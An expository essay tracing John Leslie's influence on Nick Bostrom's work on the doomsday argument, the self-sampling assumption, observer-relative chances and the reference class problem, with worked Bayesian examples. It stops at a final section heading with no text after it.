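# John Leslie's influence on Nick Bostrom's anthropic reasoning and existential risk work

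## Leslie's doomsday argument and how Bostrom came to it

The doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last. About 60 billion people had been born by 2000, and defenders of the argument treat that number as evidence about how many more will follow. People alive now are among the very first humans if humanity goes on to fill the galaxy, but somewhere in the middle if it dies out within a few centuries. Defenders conclude that our place in the sequence of human births should raise our estimate of the risk of early extinction.

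The philosopher John Leslie was the first to discuss the doomsday argument in print. He has also written on why the universe appears fit for life, and on the neoplatonic idea that an ethical principle might have brought it into existence. His book *The End of the World* (1996) discusses the doomsday argument and surveys threats to humankind. Nick Bostrom worked on the argument from the late 1990s and learned much of what he knew about it from Leslie. He defended it against several critics, though he came to think it fails. In 2002 he published a theory of how to reason from the fact that one exists as an observer, and a paper that introduced the concept of existential risk.

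### Observation selection effects

Bostrom (2002) begins *Anthropic Bias* with an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. You catch a hundred fish in a pond, and every one is longer than six inches. If small fish slip through your net, the catch is not evidence that the pond has no small fish, because you would have caught only large ones either way.

An observation selection effect is a bias of this kind in which the filter is the observer. Nobody can have a piece of evidence unless somebody exists in a position to have it, and this precondition can skew the evidence. Bostrom calls reasoning that tries to detect and correct for such biases anthropic reasoning. (The word is unfortunate, since nothing here depends on the observers being human. The cosmologist Brandon Carter, who coined "anthropic principle" in 1974, regrets the choice.)

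The fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth doesn't show that it evolves on most planets like ours. Even if it evolves on only one such planet in a billion, anyone who asks the question will live on one of those planets or trace their origin to one. So the observation fits the hypotheses that intelligent life is common and that it is rare equally well, provided the cosmos is big enough that such life would have arisen somewhere under either. More data of the same sort wouldn't help. Bostrom imagines a telepathic survey that asks all the aliens in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on their planets too. They would all answer yes, which wouldn't tell us how often it evolves.

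Here the selection effect removes evidence we thought we had. In the doomsday argument, by contrast, considering our position as observers seems to give us evidence about the future of our species that we had overlooked.

### Who devised the argument

Carter thought of the doomsday argument first but, by Bostrom's account, did not publish on it. Leslie heard rumours of it from the physicist Frank Tipler and set it out clearly in print in 1989. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) credits Carter with originating it. The astrophysicist Richard Gott arrived at a version independently and published it in *Nature* in 1993. Bostrom names a few others who seem to have had the idea, including the physicist H. B. Nielsen in 1981, though Tipler may have influenced Nielsen.

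The claim about Carter is uncertain. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen cites a 1983 publication by Carter and McCrea for what he calls the "Carter-Leslie" argument. When someone on a mailing list asked in July 1997 for peer-reviewed material on the subject, Bostrom replied that there were several articles by Carter and by Leslie, though he may have meant only Carter's publications on anthropic reasoning in general. But it was Leslie who wrote about doomsday at length, in a book and over a dozen academic papers, and Bostrom worked from that book.

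### Leslie's version, premise by premise

Leslie argues mostly through analogies and thought experiments and spends much of his effort answering objections, so any short statement of his version of the doomsday argument makes it look more orderly than it is. The argument relies on a preference for seeing oneself as typical, an estimate of the actual dangers, and a rule for combining the two.

The preference appears in a 1990 passage that Bostrom quotes, in which Leslie considers his place in all of human history, past and future. If humanity survives for millions of years and spreads through the galaxy, he might be among the first 0.00001 per cent of humans ever to live. If it is about to die out, his position is ordinary, because population has grown so fast that up to about 30 per cent of all humans so far are alive now. Lacking evidence to the contrary, he thinks, one should take one's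 position to be "fairly typical rather than highly untypical", which favours the shorter history. (In 1999 Leslie put the share of humans alive today at roughly ten per cent, which fits Bostrom's count of 60 billion births better but doesn't change the reasoning.) Bostrom found this preference rather vague and later made it more precise as the self-sampling assumption, on which one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in some suitable class.

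The doomsday argument requires a prior probability for each hypothesis about humanity's future, as well as the assumption of typicality. The prior is the probability one gives a hypothesis before considering one's own place in the birth order. Leslie bases his priors on actual threats such as nuclear war and disease, which is why his book includes a long survey of dangers alongside the philosophical argument.

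Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability of a hypothesis, which is the probability one should assign to it after taking the new evidence into account. The posterior equals the hypothesis's prior probability times the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, divided by the sum of the same products for all the hypotheses being compared.

Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996) illustrates the rule with two urns. One holds ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 upwards, and you don't know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. If you started from even odds, you should be about 99.999 per cent sure that you drew from the small urn. Carter and Leslie ask us to treat possible human races as the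 urns and people, numbered in order of birth, as the balls.

For the human case Bostrom uses two hypotheses in *Anthropic Bias*, and pretends for simplicity that they are the only ones:

- H1: there will have been 200 billion humans in total.
- H2: there will have been 200 trillion humans in total.

Suppose that your study of the dangers leaves you optimistic, and you give H1 a prior of 5 per cent and H2 a prior of 95 per cent. Now bring in your birth rank, R, your position in the order of all human births, which is about 60 billion. If you reason as though you were a random human, each rank is equally likely on a given hypothesis. So the probability of having exactly your rank is 1 in 200 billion on H1 and 1 in 200 trillion on H2. Bayes' theorem then gives:

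P(H1 | R) = (0.05 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion) ≈ 0.98

The odds of H1, the smaller total, start at 1 to 19, a probability of 5 per cent. Your birth rank is a thousand times more likely on H1 than on H2, so the odds become 1,000 to 19, a probability of about 98 per cent. This increase requires no new evidence about specific threats such as asteroids.

In the 1996 paper, Bostrom argues that the calculation depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, not on how small they are. He is replying to the natural objection that any particular birth rank is improbable, so nothing can follow from having an improbable one. The ratio would be the same for any rank up to 200 billion, and a higher rank would have refuted H1 outright.

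This last point matters, because it also shows why there has to be some shift. Bostrom brings it out with a thought experiment that he found in Leslie's book. You sit in an isolation chamber with amnesia, ignorant of your birth rank, and consider whether few or many humans will ever have lived. If you were to learn that your rank is too high for the "few" hypothesis, that hypothesis would be finished. But if one possible answer would lower its probability, the opposite answer has to raise it, or your beliefs are inconsistent. In real life, of course, we were never in the chamber and have always known roughly when we live. Bostrom's response at that stage was that it makes no difference when you acquired a piece of evidence if you have never taken its full implications into account. (He later came to think this step needed much more support than he had given it.)

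### A shift in probability, not a forecast

Leslie insists that the argument does not show that doom will strike soon. It changes your prior probability, and the result still depends on what that prior was. With the same two totals, a prior of one in a thousand for H1 gives a posterior of about 50 per cent, while a prior of one in a million gives about one in a thousand. In the second case you are still confident of a long future, but less so than before.

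"Soon" is also an exaggeration, since H1 leaves 140 billion births to come. Bostrom elsewhere in the chapter uses a steady population of 12 billion people who each live for 80 years, and at that rate those births would take over nine centuries. A lower birth rate or much longer lives would extend the period. In a mailing-list post of 28 August 1998, Bostrom complained that the argument's name is misleading and wrote that he did not take it to conclude that doom was likely to come soon, "or maybe even ever". He saw it as a constraint on which scenarios for the future are plausible.

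Leslie himself weakens the conclusion further. He thinks the world is probably indeterministic, in which case the number of future humans may not yet be fixed, unlike the number of balls in an urn. He also thinks we can change the odds. Someone convinced that the risks are larger than they seemed has more reason to work for nuclear disarmament or early warning of meteors, so Leslie treats the argument as a reason for caution rather than despair.

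### Why Bostrom preferred Leslie to Gott

Gott starts from a general method he calls the delta t argument. If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are in the middle 95 per cent of its lifespan. At the start of that period, the thing's future is 39 times as long as its past, and at the end it is one thirty-ninth as long. So you can be 95 per cent confident that the thing will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. Gott applied this to the Berlin Wall, which he had seen in 1969 when it was eight years old, and it came down well within his limits.

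Applying the method to humanity means counting births instead of years, because the population has not been constant. With 60 billion births so far, the range for future births is 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion. Gott also concludes that the chance of our colonising the galaxy is at most about one in a billion.

Bostrom's main objection to Gott, in the chapter of *Anthropic Bias* called *The Doomsday Argument*, is that Gott leaves out the priors. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine belonging to a terrorist group that has its explosives ready to blow up Stonehenge that night. A member of the group would be foolish to estimate the monument's future from its age. Gott could restrict his method to cases where we know nothing else relevant, but then he couldn't use it on the human species, because we know a good deal about our prospects. Leslie's method includes such knowledge in the prior, so it affects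 the answer.

Bostrom's second objection is that Gott overlooks a selection effect. Something long-lived can be observed at more moments than something short-lived. If you could just as well have looked before it began or after it ended, finding it in existence is some evidence that it lasts a long time, which counts against Gott's estimate. Bostrom made both points in a 1997 paper, and they explain why he chose to test Leslie's version of the doomsday argument rather than Gott's. He thought even Leslie's version fell short in several ways, and he tried to repair it before judging it.

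### The record of contact

The 1996 paper is the earliest of Bostrom's texts on the subject discussed here. The surviving version treats 1997 as the present and lists works up to 1998, so he must have revised it. By then he was already working from *The End of the World*. He refers readers to Leslie for answers to most of the standard objections and thanks him for comments.

Bostrom was also already disagreeing with Leslie. In one of the paper's thought experiments, 303 people are asleep in four buildings. Three buildings hold a hundred people each, one per floor, and the fourth holds three, on its lowest floors. An experimenter picks a building at random and wakes everyone in it. You wake up and find that you are on the second floor. Someone who copies the doomsday calculation starts with a 75 per cent chance of being in a full building, then lowers it to 8 per cent because you are much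 more likely to be on the second floor if only three floors are occupied. Bostrom's answer was 75 per cent. He argued that being awake had already raised the probability of a full building to 99 per cent, and that learning the floor only brings it back down to 75 per cent.

Leslie accepted the comparison with our own situation only if the experimenter runs the experiment just once. Bostrom took Leslie's reasoning seriously and looked for exactly where it might fail. He admitted that the condition might sound bizarre, explained why it wasn't, and then proposed a correction: the number of people who exist whatever the outcome is what matters, not the number of repetitions.

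Meanwhile, Bostrom was recommending Leslie to others. In *The Doomsday argument*, a post to a mailing list about transhumanism (the view that technology can and should greatly extend human capacities), Bostrom (1997) called the argument a potential refutation of the core of the transhumanist outlook. He advised anyone with an easy rebuttal to look at Leslie's book first, and three days later he named the book as the best source on the subject. On 12 August 1998, in a thread about the same book, he called the argument "probably the most important thing that has happened in philosophy for a long time". This was an offhand remark to a friendly audience and shouldn't be given too much weight, but he added that he was currently researching the argument. That November he attended a London conference devoted to it, and the following year he published a defence of it, *The Doomsday Argument is Alive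 and Kicking*, in the journal *Mind*. He sorted a critique by Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver into five objections to the "Carter-Leslie Doomsday argument" and rejected them all.

The research became Bostrom's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (Bostrom 2000), which the examiners approved in July 2000. In the acknowledgements, Bostrom says he is grateful to Leslie "in a superlative way" and mentions Leslie's patience in explaining his views when Bostrom was new to the field. These thanks are more specific than the formal ones common in theses, and they are good evidence that Leslie taught Bostrom in person as well as through his books.

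The thanks in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) are weaker evidence. Leslie is one of thirteen people Bostrom thanks there for their comments, although Bostrom also calls his book "excellent" in a note. But in *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom includes Carter and Gott in a long alphabetical list of helpers, then singles out Leslie for "his exceedingly helpful guidance". Four section headings in that book include Leslie's name, one of them "Leslie's argument, and why it fails".

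## From Leslie's typical observer to the self-sampling assumption

Leslie's doomsday argument starts from a preference for thinking of one's own position as "fairly typical". Your birth rank then counts in favour of a shorter human history over a longer one, but Leslie's wording doesn't settle how strongly. Suppose that either 200 billion or 400 billion humans will ever live. A birth rank of 60 billion puts you 30 per cent of the way through the shorter history and 15 per cent of the way through the longer one, and neither position is strikingly odd.

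In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom formulates the self-sampling assumption as the rule that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in one's reference class. If that class is all humans, your birth rank has a probability of 1 in 200 billion on the hypothesis that there will be 200 billion humans in total, and 1 in 400 billion on the hypothesis that there will be 400 billion, so it favours the shorter history by two to one. More generally, given a hypothesis about the world, the probability that you have a certain property equals the share of observers in the reference class who have it.

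Bostrom writes "as if" because he doesn't suppose that anyone actually drew lots to decide who you would be. His assumption is a rule about how confident to be, and it leaves open who belongs to the reference class and whether all its members count equally. He assumes equal weights in simple cases, but had far more trouble with the reference class. He calls the formulation preliminary and compares it to Wittgenstein's ladder, which you kick away after climbing it.

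### Why surprise was not enough

*Anthropic Bias* introduces the need for such a rule with another subject Leslie wrote about, the apparent fine-tuning of the universe for life. Galaxies would not have formed if the early universe had expanded very slightly faster, and the universe would have collapsed within a fraction of a second if it had expanded very slightly slower. One possible explanation is that a vast number of universes exist with different physical constants, and observers find themselves in one of the few that allow life. Bostrom asks whether fine-tuning is evidence that these other universes exist.

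The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1987 that one version of this inference repeats a gambler's mistake. A gambler walks into a room, sees a double six and concludes that there have probably been many rolls already. Leslie was one of three people who replied independently that Hacking's story contains no observation selection effect. Bostrom agrees, and shows how to add one by having the gambler wait outside until somebody rolls a double six. Seeing a double six on entering is then evidence of many rolls.

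Bostrom disagrees with Leslie about why fine-tuning needs an explanation. In *Universes* (1989), Leslie suggested that the main, and perhaps only, reason for refusing to put something down to chance is that we glimpse "some tidy way in which it might be explained". With a fair coin, a hundred heads in a row is as probable as any other exact sequence of a hundred tosses, but a biased coin would neatly explain it.

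Bostrom tests this idea using the philosopher Paul Horwich's more formal version. On Horwich's account, an event is surprising if it was very improbable given what we believed about the circumstances, if it makes those beliefs much less credible, and if some rival hypothesis would have made it almost certain. The rival must also have been unlikely beforehand, but not extremely unlikely. Fine-tuning meets these conditions if we assume that a suitable collection of universes would make a universe like ours almost certain. But a universe containing only some particular pattern of light is just as improbable as ours, and we could make the same assumption about it. Every possible universe would then be surprising, so surprise couldn't be what makes fine-tuning special.

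To break the tie, we would need a separate argument that many universes make our observations more probable without doing the same for the pattern of light. Anyone who had that argument could put the probabilities straight into Bayes' theorem without appealing to surprise. This is a good objection to Leslie's argument but not to his conclusion. Bostrom also concludes that fine-tuning can support the hypothesis of many universes, provided the single-universe theories that fit the facts are complicated and contrived. He still needed a way to work out how probable a theory makes it that *we* observe what we do.

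### What came from Carter, Leslie and Gott

In 1974, Carter tried to state the general lesson of observation selection effects. His weak anthropic principle is that our location in the universe must be privileged at least enough to be compatible with our existence as observers. His strong principle is that the universe must allow observers to exist at some stage. Critics have called these principles both empty and wildly speculative, and Bostrom grants that the wording allows either reading.

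Leslie took the anthropic principles to be tautologies. Observers can find themselves only in places and universes where observers are possible. He defended the principles' usefulness with an example. If three groups of four lions entered a wood and eleven lions came out, the tautology that three fours make twelve helps to explain why you should stay away. Bostrom accepts this defence and points out that the principles explain something only when combined with a substantive assumption about the world, such as the existence of many universes.

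Bostrom still finds Carter's principles too weak, and his reason comes from cosmology. Black holes emit matter at random, so each has some minute chance of emitting a human brain in any given state. In a big enough cosmos, every observation a human could make will be made somewhere by such a brain. Bostrom calls these brains freak observers. On one theory of such a cosmos, the background radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, which is what astronomers measure. On another, it is 3.1 kelvin. Both theories make it practically certain that somebody somewhere observes 2.7, so the fact that somebody does can't favour either. Carter's principles don't help, because freak observers can turn up even in universes hostile to ordinary life.

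With the self-sampling assumption, the evidence becomes that *we* observe 2.7 kelvin. On the 3.1 theory, only a tiny fraction of observers do so, all of them deluded in some way, whereas on the 2.7 theory everyone who measures competently does. The measurement therefore strongly favours the 2.7 theory, which is the conclusion any astronomer would have drawn anyway. Carter's principles follow as special cases, because a region without observers contributes nobody to the sample and the probability of finding yourself there is therefore zero.

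Gott had already used random sampling in his 1993 "Copernican anthropic principle", which treats your location as "picked at random" from those of all the intelligent observers who ever live, and assumes that you could have been any of them. Bostrom considers this closer to correct than any earlier formulation, but he dislikes the suggestion that something did the picking. That would be apt if God threw darts at a map of the cosmos and created a body wherever one landed. Bostrom also prefers not to take a position on whether you could have been someone else. His more serious complaint is that Gott neglects prior probabilities.

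Another precedent was the "human randomness assumption" that William Eckhardt, a critic of the doomsday argument, described in 1997. Under this assumption, we may treat our birth rank as a random draw from all persons who ever live. Bostrom (1999) cites it in a note in a draft of *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?* and objects to the word "human", since the reasoning applies to observers of any kind.

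Little of the self-sampling assumption's wording comes from Leslie. Bostrom introduces the assumption (SSA) by way of Carter and Gott, and only three chapters later, in chapter 6, does he say that it can be seen as an explication of Leslie's "rather vague idea". He also states that Leslie "never formulates SSA". But in the 1999 draft, which is a reply to Leslie, Bostrom introduces the assumption as the premise that one of Leslie's arguments depends on, and adds that "we can call it the self-sampling assumption", though he may have used the name elsewhere before. So he had found the rule in Leslie's reasoning as well as in Gott's definition. Leslie also placed it in a Bayesian framework, which Gott did not, and supplied some of the best examples of how to use it.

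### Four thought experiments

Bostrom defends the self-sampling assumption partly by its use in science, where he draws mostly on physicists. For example, Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole is disordered and that we live in a region that is orderly by chance. The standard objection is that a far smaller orderly region would have been enough for observers to exist. If Boltzmann were right, small orderly regions would be so much more common than large ones that almost all observers would live in them. Given the self-sampling assumption, finding ourselves in a huge one is therefore strong evidence against his suggestion.

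The rest of the defence consists of thought experiments, and Leslie devised two of the four main ones.

The simplest thought experiment is Dungeon, in which the world consists of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this but can't see the colour of their own cell. Bostrom argues that if you are one of them, you should be 90 per cent confident that your cell is blue, and most people he asked agreed.

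If all hundred prisoners bet on blue, ninety win, but Bostrom sees that counting winners isn't enough to settle what probability they should give. A list telling each prisoner by name which colour to bet on could produce a hundred winners, but no prisoner could tell the right list from the many wrong ones. Prisoners who were certain of blue would also produce ninety winners, but they would accept a bet on blue at any odds, and as a group they could lose any amount. If all the prisoners must give the same probability, 90 per cent is the only one that protects them from bets on which they are collectively sure to lose. This holds however they came to be in their cells, even if they had been there since the beginning of time and no lottery had taken place.

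Other knowledge about yourself still affects the probability. If you learn that ten of the people in blue cells have a birthmark that you lack, your probability of being in a blue cell falls to 80 in 90. This makes precise Leslie's proviso that you should think yourself typical only when "lacking evidence to the contrary".

**Emeralds** comes from *The End of the World*, where Leslie uses it to answer an objection to the doomsday argument. According to a fixed plan, three people receive an emerald in one century, and five thousand receive one in a much later century. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. Leslie advises betting on the later one, because if everyone with an emerald bet on the earlier one, three people would win and five thousand would lose. Self-sampling gives the later century a probability of 5,000 in 5,003, or about 99.94 per cent. Counting bets needs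 the same support here as in Dungeon, but Emeralds adds the idea that people who never live at the same time can belong to one reference class, which the doomsday argument requires.

In Leslie's second case, which Bostrom calls Two Batches, the plan is to rear three humans of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex many centuries later. You know that you are female but not which sex was to have the large batch. Leslie concludes that the large batch was almost certainly female. He rejects the objection that, because your genes are female, you were bound to find yourself female whatever the plan was.

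Bostrom takes Two Batches to show that men and women can share a reference class, and he thinks similar examples would work for tall and short people or rich and poor ones. The inference also runs in the opposite direction from Dungeon and Emeralds, where you know how people are distributed and work out where you probably are. In Two Batches you start from a fact about yourself, which you have presumably always known, and draw a conclusion about the world. The doomsday argument has this form too, but it compares futures with different numbers of people, while Two Batches has 5,003 people whichever sex is more numerous.

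**Incubator**, Bostrom's own case, removes this difference. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On tails, it creates one room containing a man with a black beard. On heads, it creates that room and a second one, whose occupant has a white beard. You wake up in the dark in one of the rooms, knowing all this. Then the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. How confident should you be that the coin landed tails before the lights come on, and how confident afterward?

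It is tempting to say one half both times, since the coin was fair. Bostrom replies that a white beard would have proved heads, so a black one must count against heads to some extent. (He makes the same move with the isolation chamber he found in Leslie's book.) This shows which way your probability should move, and self-sampling shows how far. On tails every observer has a black beard, and on heads half of them do:

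P(Tails | black beard) = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

So your probability of tails rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The larger world becomes less probable because you have the only beard colour that exists in the smaller one, much as a low birth rank counts against a long human future. This answer is less secure than the one in Dungeon because it depends on rejecting the self-indication assumption, which gives tails a probability of 1/3 in the dark and 1/2 in the light. Bostrom also reconsidered the case later in the book.

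### Observer-relative chances

In a 1997 paper in the journal *Inquiry*, Leslie argued that reasoning of this kind has a strange consequence. In his example, a hundred women are divided at random into a group of ninety-five and a group of five, and a coin toss decides which is called the Heads group and which the Tails group. An outsider should think it 50 per cent likely that the Heads group is larger. But each woman should be 95 per cent confident that her own group is larger, whether or not she has learned its name. Leslie concluded that probabilities can differ between observers for reasons other than a difference in what they know. He didn't count this against anthropic reasoning: "Any air of paradox must not prevent us from accepting these things."

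The stakes were higher than the example suggests. As Bostrom notes in the draft, someone less convinced by the doomsday argument could turn Leslie's result into a refutation of the assumption behind it. Bostrom, in the chapter *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?* of his book, sets out the reasoning for a woman called Liz who is in the larger group, which happens to be the Heads group:

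1. Liz is 95 per cent confident that the group she is in is the larger one.
2. The group she is in is the Heads group.
3. So Liz is 95 per cent confident that the Heads group is the larger one.
4. An outsider is only 50 per cent confident of this.
5. So probabilities are relative to the observer.

The mistake is in step 3, because Liz doesn't know that her group is the Heads group. Until she does, she should, like the outsider, be 50 per cent confident that the Heads group is larger. The philosopher Gottlob Frege made the underlying point with two names for Venus. Someone who doesn't know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet can believe something about Hesperus without believing it about Phosphorus.

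This reconstruction is slightly unfair to Leslie, who didn't quite assert step 3. He wrote that a woman gives the 95 per cent to her group under the description "the group I am in". But without step 3, Liz and the outsider no longer disagree about any one statement, so the paradox disappears.

Bostrom then looks for a way to restore the difference between the insider's odds and the outsider's. If someone tells Liz that she is in the Heads group, she should become 95 per cent confident that it is the larger group, but now she knows something the outsider doesn't. If the outsider learns it too, his answer depends on how he picked Liz. If he picked her at random from all hundred women, he would also say 95 per cent. If he picked her from the larger group, he would be certain, and so would Liz if he told her how he had chosen her. Anyone who gave insiders and outsiders different odds when they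 had the same information would lose money in the long run, since the Heads group is the larger one in half of all trials.

There is a milder kind of observer-relativity that Bostrom does accept. A fair coin is tossed in an empty world. Heads leads to the creation of ten people and tails to the creation of one, and these people make up the group. One further person, the bookie, exists either way. Everyone knows the set-up and knows whether they are the bookie or in the group. By self-sampling, the probability of being the bookie is 1/11 on heads and 1/2 on tails, while the probability of being in the group is 10/11 on heads and 1/2 on tails. With even odds on the coin, Bayes' theorem gives:

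P(Heads | I am the bookie) = (1/11) ÷ (1/11 + 1/2) = 2/13, or about 15 per cent

P(Heads | I am in the group) = (10/11) ÷ (10/11 + 1/2) = 20/31, or about 65 per cent

So rational people who agree on every impersonal fact about the set-up can disagree about the coin, because each knows different things about who they are. Bostrom sees no paradox in this. But it would be awkward if the assumption led them to bet against each other, each expecting to gain.

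He shows that it doesn't, at least in a wide range of cases like this one. Suppose each member of the group pays the bookie some amount on heads and receives a dollar on tails. A member who gives heads a 65 per cent probability should pay at most 55 cents. The bookie thinks heads much less likely, but she collects from ten people on heads and pays only one on tails, so she needs at least 55 cents from each. At that price, neither side expects a profit. If the bookie bets against just one member, a member who learns that she is the one selected has new evidence for tails, because her selection was certain only on tails. Her probability of heads drops to 2/13, the same as the bookie's.

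Leslie saw the criticism before it was published, since Bostrom thanks him for comments on an earlier draft. Bostrom doesn't record whether Leslie accepted it, and the 2002 chapter repeats it without mentioning a reply. By correcting Leslie, Bostrom also protected the premise they shared. The abstract of the published paper, *Observer-Relative Chances In Anthropic Reasoning?* (Bostrom 2000), presents the result as possible new support for the doomsday argument. In the book, Bostrom claims such support only for the self-sampling assumption.

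## Why Bostrom found the doomsday argument inconclusive

Bostrom says he has probably come across over a hundred objections to the doomsday argument, many of which contradict one another. He and Leslie reject most of them. One popular objection is that a Cro-Magnon could have used the argument and would have been badly wrong. Bostrom replies that any method based on probabilities will mislead people in exceptional positions. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all humans, nine out of ten will be right.

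Both men also reject the self-indication assumption, which is a greater threat to the doomsday argument because it would cancel it exactly. On this assumption, your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. In the example with totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans, the odds of the smaller total start at 1 to 19. The larger total has a thousand times as many people, so your existence lowers the odds to 1 to 19,000. Your birth rank then raises them a thousandfold, back to 1 to 19.

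### Does your existence favour large populations?

According to Bostrom's 1996 paper, one of Leslie's favourite objections to the assumption is that it makes you certain the world contains infinitely many observers if you give that hypothesis any chance at all, so you could settle the size of the universe without making any observations.

In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom repeats this objection and adds a thought experiment called the Presumptuous Philosopher. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which they consider equally likely. On one theory the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will refute one of the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is about a trillion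 times more likely to be true. Bostrom doubts that this reasoning justifies skipping the experiment.

Knowing your birth rank can't correct the presumptuous philosopher's bias toward theories with more observers. To cancel that bias, you would have to know your rank among all observers in the cosmos, and if there are aliens, you know only your rank among humans.

The assumption has defenders, including the physicist Ken Olum, and the best case for it comes from repeated trials. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin a thousand times, and creates ten people for each heads and one for each tails. About 5,000 of the 5,500 people are created after heads, so each person should be about 91 per cent confident of being in that group. Leslie and Bostrom both accept this, but a defender can ask why the answer should fall to 50 per cent if the machine tosses the coin only once. A defender can also accept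 the philosopher's conclusion and point out that, if both of the physicists' worlds existed, self-sampling itself would make you a trillion times more likely to live in the larger one.

The reply is that after a single toss only one of the two groups ever exists. The other group is merely possible people, who can't find themselves anywhere. Bostrom says the assumption would be right if someone had drawn your description from an urn containing all possible observers and then checked whether you were real. But you could never have learned that you weren't real. In 1996 Bostrom called his own case persuasive but not conclusive. By 2002 he was recommending without reservation that we reject the assumption.

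### Who belongs in the reference class

Leslie and Bostrom disagree most sharply about the reference class. In *The End of the World*, Leslie suggested that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on it". He argued that the doomsday argument serves as a warning even if we consider only the next few centuries, because those centuries will be heavily populated unless disaster strikes. He thought people in that period were unlikely to transfer human thought processes to machines in a way that would lead anyone to call the machines human.

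Bostrom objects that many people who had studied the question expected machines with human-level thought in the first half of this century. The progress of AI since then supports him, but his objection is slightly off the point, since a machine could match human thought without anyone calling it human. Leslie also wrote, in Times Higher Education's *The end is nigh*, that it was far from clear that computers would ever be conscious, however smart they became. It is harder to answer Bostrom's other objection, that the argument itself may be flawed if nobody can say who belongs in the reference class.

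Leslie proposed that who counts as human should depend on the question being asked. To count the red balls in an urn, you have to choose where red ends and pink begins, but any boundary will do as long as you stick to it. Similarly, he thought you could count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence as human if their survival interested you, and leave them out otherwise.

This freedom causes a problem. Suppose you choose the class of everyone born on or after the day you were born. You were among its first members, so you should apparently have expected humanity to die out almost at once. Leslie's answer, which he credited to Carter, was to adjust the prior probabilities. The chance of humanity ending in the week of your birth was so tiny that even a large increase would leave it small.

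Bostrom's counterexample uses the class of people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose you are sure that this class will die out exactly when humanity does, and you give a 25 per cent probability to this happening before 2100. Bostrom supplies no population figures, so the totals in this table are made up:

| Reference class | Total if extinction comes before 2100 | Total if it comes later | Posterior probability of extinction before 2100 |
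|---|---|---|---|
| All humans | 80 billion | 800 billion | 77 per cent |
| People who know about Crick and Watson | 2 billion | 200 billion | 97 per cent |

The prior odds of early extinction are 1 to 3. Your rank among humans is ten times more likely if extinction comes early, which makes the odds 10 to 3. If you use your rank among those who know about Crick and Watson instead, it is a hundred times more likely, which makes the odds 100 to 3. Both results concern the same event and start from the same prior, so they can't both be right.

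The prior is supposed to express what you know about war, disease and other dangers, and none of that changes when you pick a different class. You could get 77 per cent from the smaller class by starting with a prior of about 3 per cent, but you would be choosing that number just to produce the answer you wanted. This seems decisive to me against Leslie's proposal, though it doesn't settle which class is right.

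### Leaving out the aliens

Bostrom also requires that self-sampling leave out nobody who belongs in the reference class, which he calls the no-outsider requirement. Suppose you know that the cosmos contains a million small civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million large ones of 200 trillion each. You don't know which kind humanity is, but from studying the dangers it faces, you put the probability that it is small at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19.

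A large humanity would make up a thousand times as big a share of all the people in the cosmos, aliens included, as a small one. Finding that you are human therefore lowers the odds of a small humanity from 1:19 to 1:19,000. You also find that you are among the first 200 billion humans, which is certain if humanity is small but has a probability of one in a thousand if it is large, so the odds return to 1:19. If you had ignored the aliens and treated yourself as a random human, you would have put the probability of a small humanity at 98 per cent.

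The self-indication assumption cancels the doomsday argument by the same arithmetic, but it gives weight to merely possible people. Bostrom can count these aliens without doing that because they actually exist.

The requirement also explains why you shouldn't use the argument to predict your own death. Korb and Oliver objected that someone who had just learned of the argument would have to expect to die before finishing the pair's article, because in a longer life they would be extraordinarily early in the time they know about it. Bostrom points out that the prior probability of dying so soon is tiny. You also know roughly how long other people live, which cancels the probability shift just as knowing about the alien civilisations does.

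Leslie argued against the no-outsider requirement in *The End of the World*. Bostrom suspects that Leslie's objection stems from his view of the reference class, presumably because that view would let you ignore everyone else when the question is about humans. But the requirement doesn't refute the doomsday argument, because it restores the original odds only if we know what proportion of civilisations are small. Since we don't, our early position would suggest that more civilisations die young than we had thought, and that ours is more likely to do so too.

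### Whether an open future helps

Leslie still held that the doomsday argument may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in an indeterministic world, where the number of future humans may not yet be fixed. In *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument*, Leslie (2008) also suggests that the argument may break down for an infinite sequence of experiences, which would preserve the hope of an endless afterlife. Bostrom had also questioned what the argument could mean if there will be infinitely many humans, since everyone would then be infinitely early.

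However, Bostrom disagrees with Leslie about indeterminism in a single sentence of a footnote and gives no reason. His thought experiment Quantum Joe suggests one. Joe is alone in the cosmos. He builds a quantum device that has a one in ten chance of producing a zero, and connects it to a machine that will make thousands of copies of him unless a zero comes up. Nothing fixes the result in advance. Yet if Joe reasons by self-sampling, he should be almost certain of a zero, because otherwise he would be the first of thousands. Bostrom finds this conclusion deeply counterintuitive but coherent, since the physical chance doesn't reflect what Joe knows about his own position. If so, indeterminism doesn't block the doomsday argument either.

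### From observers to observer-moments

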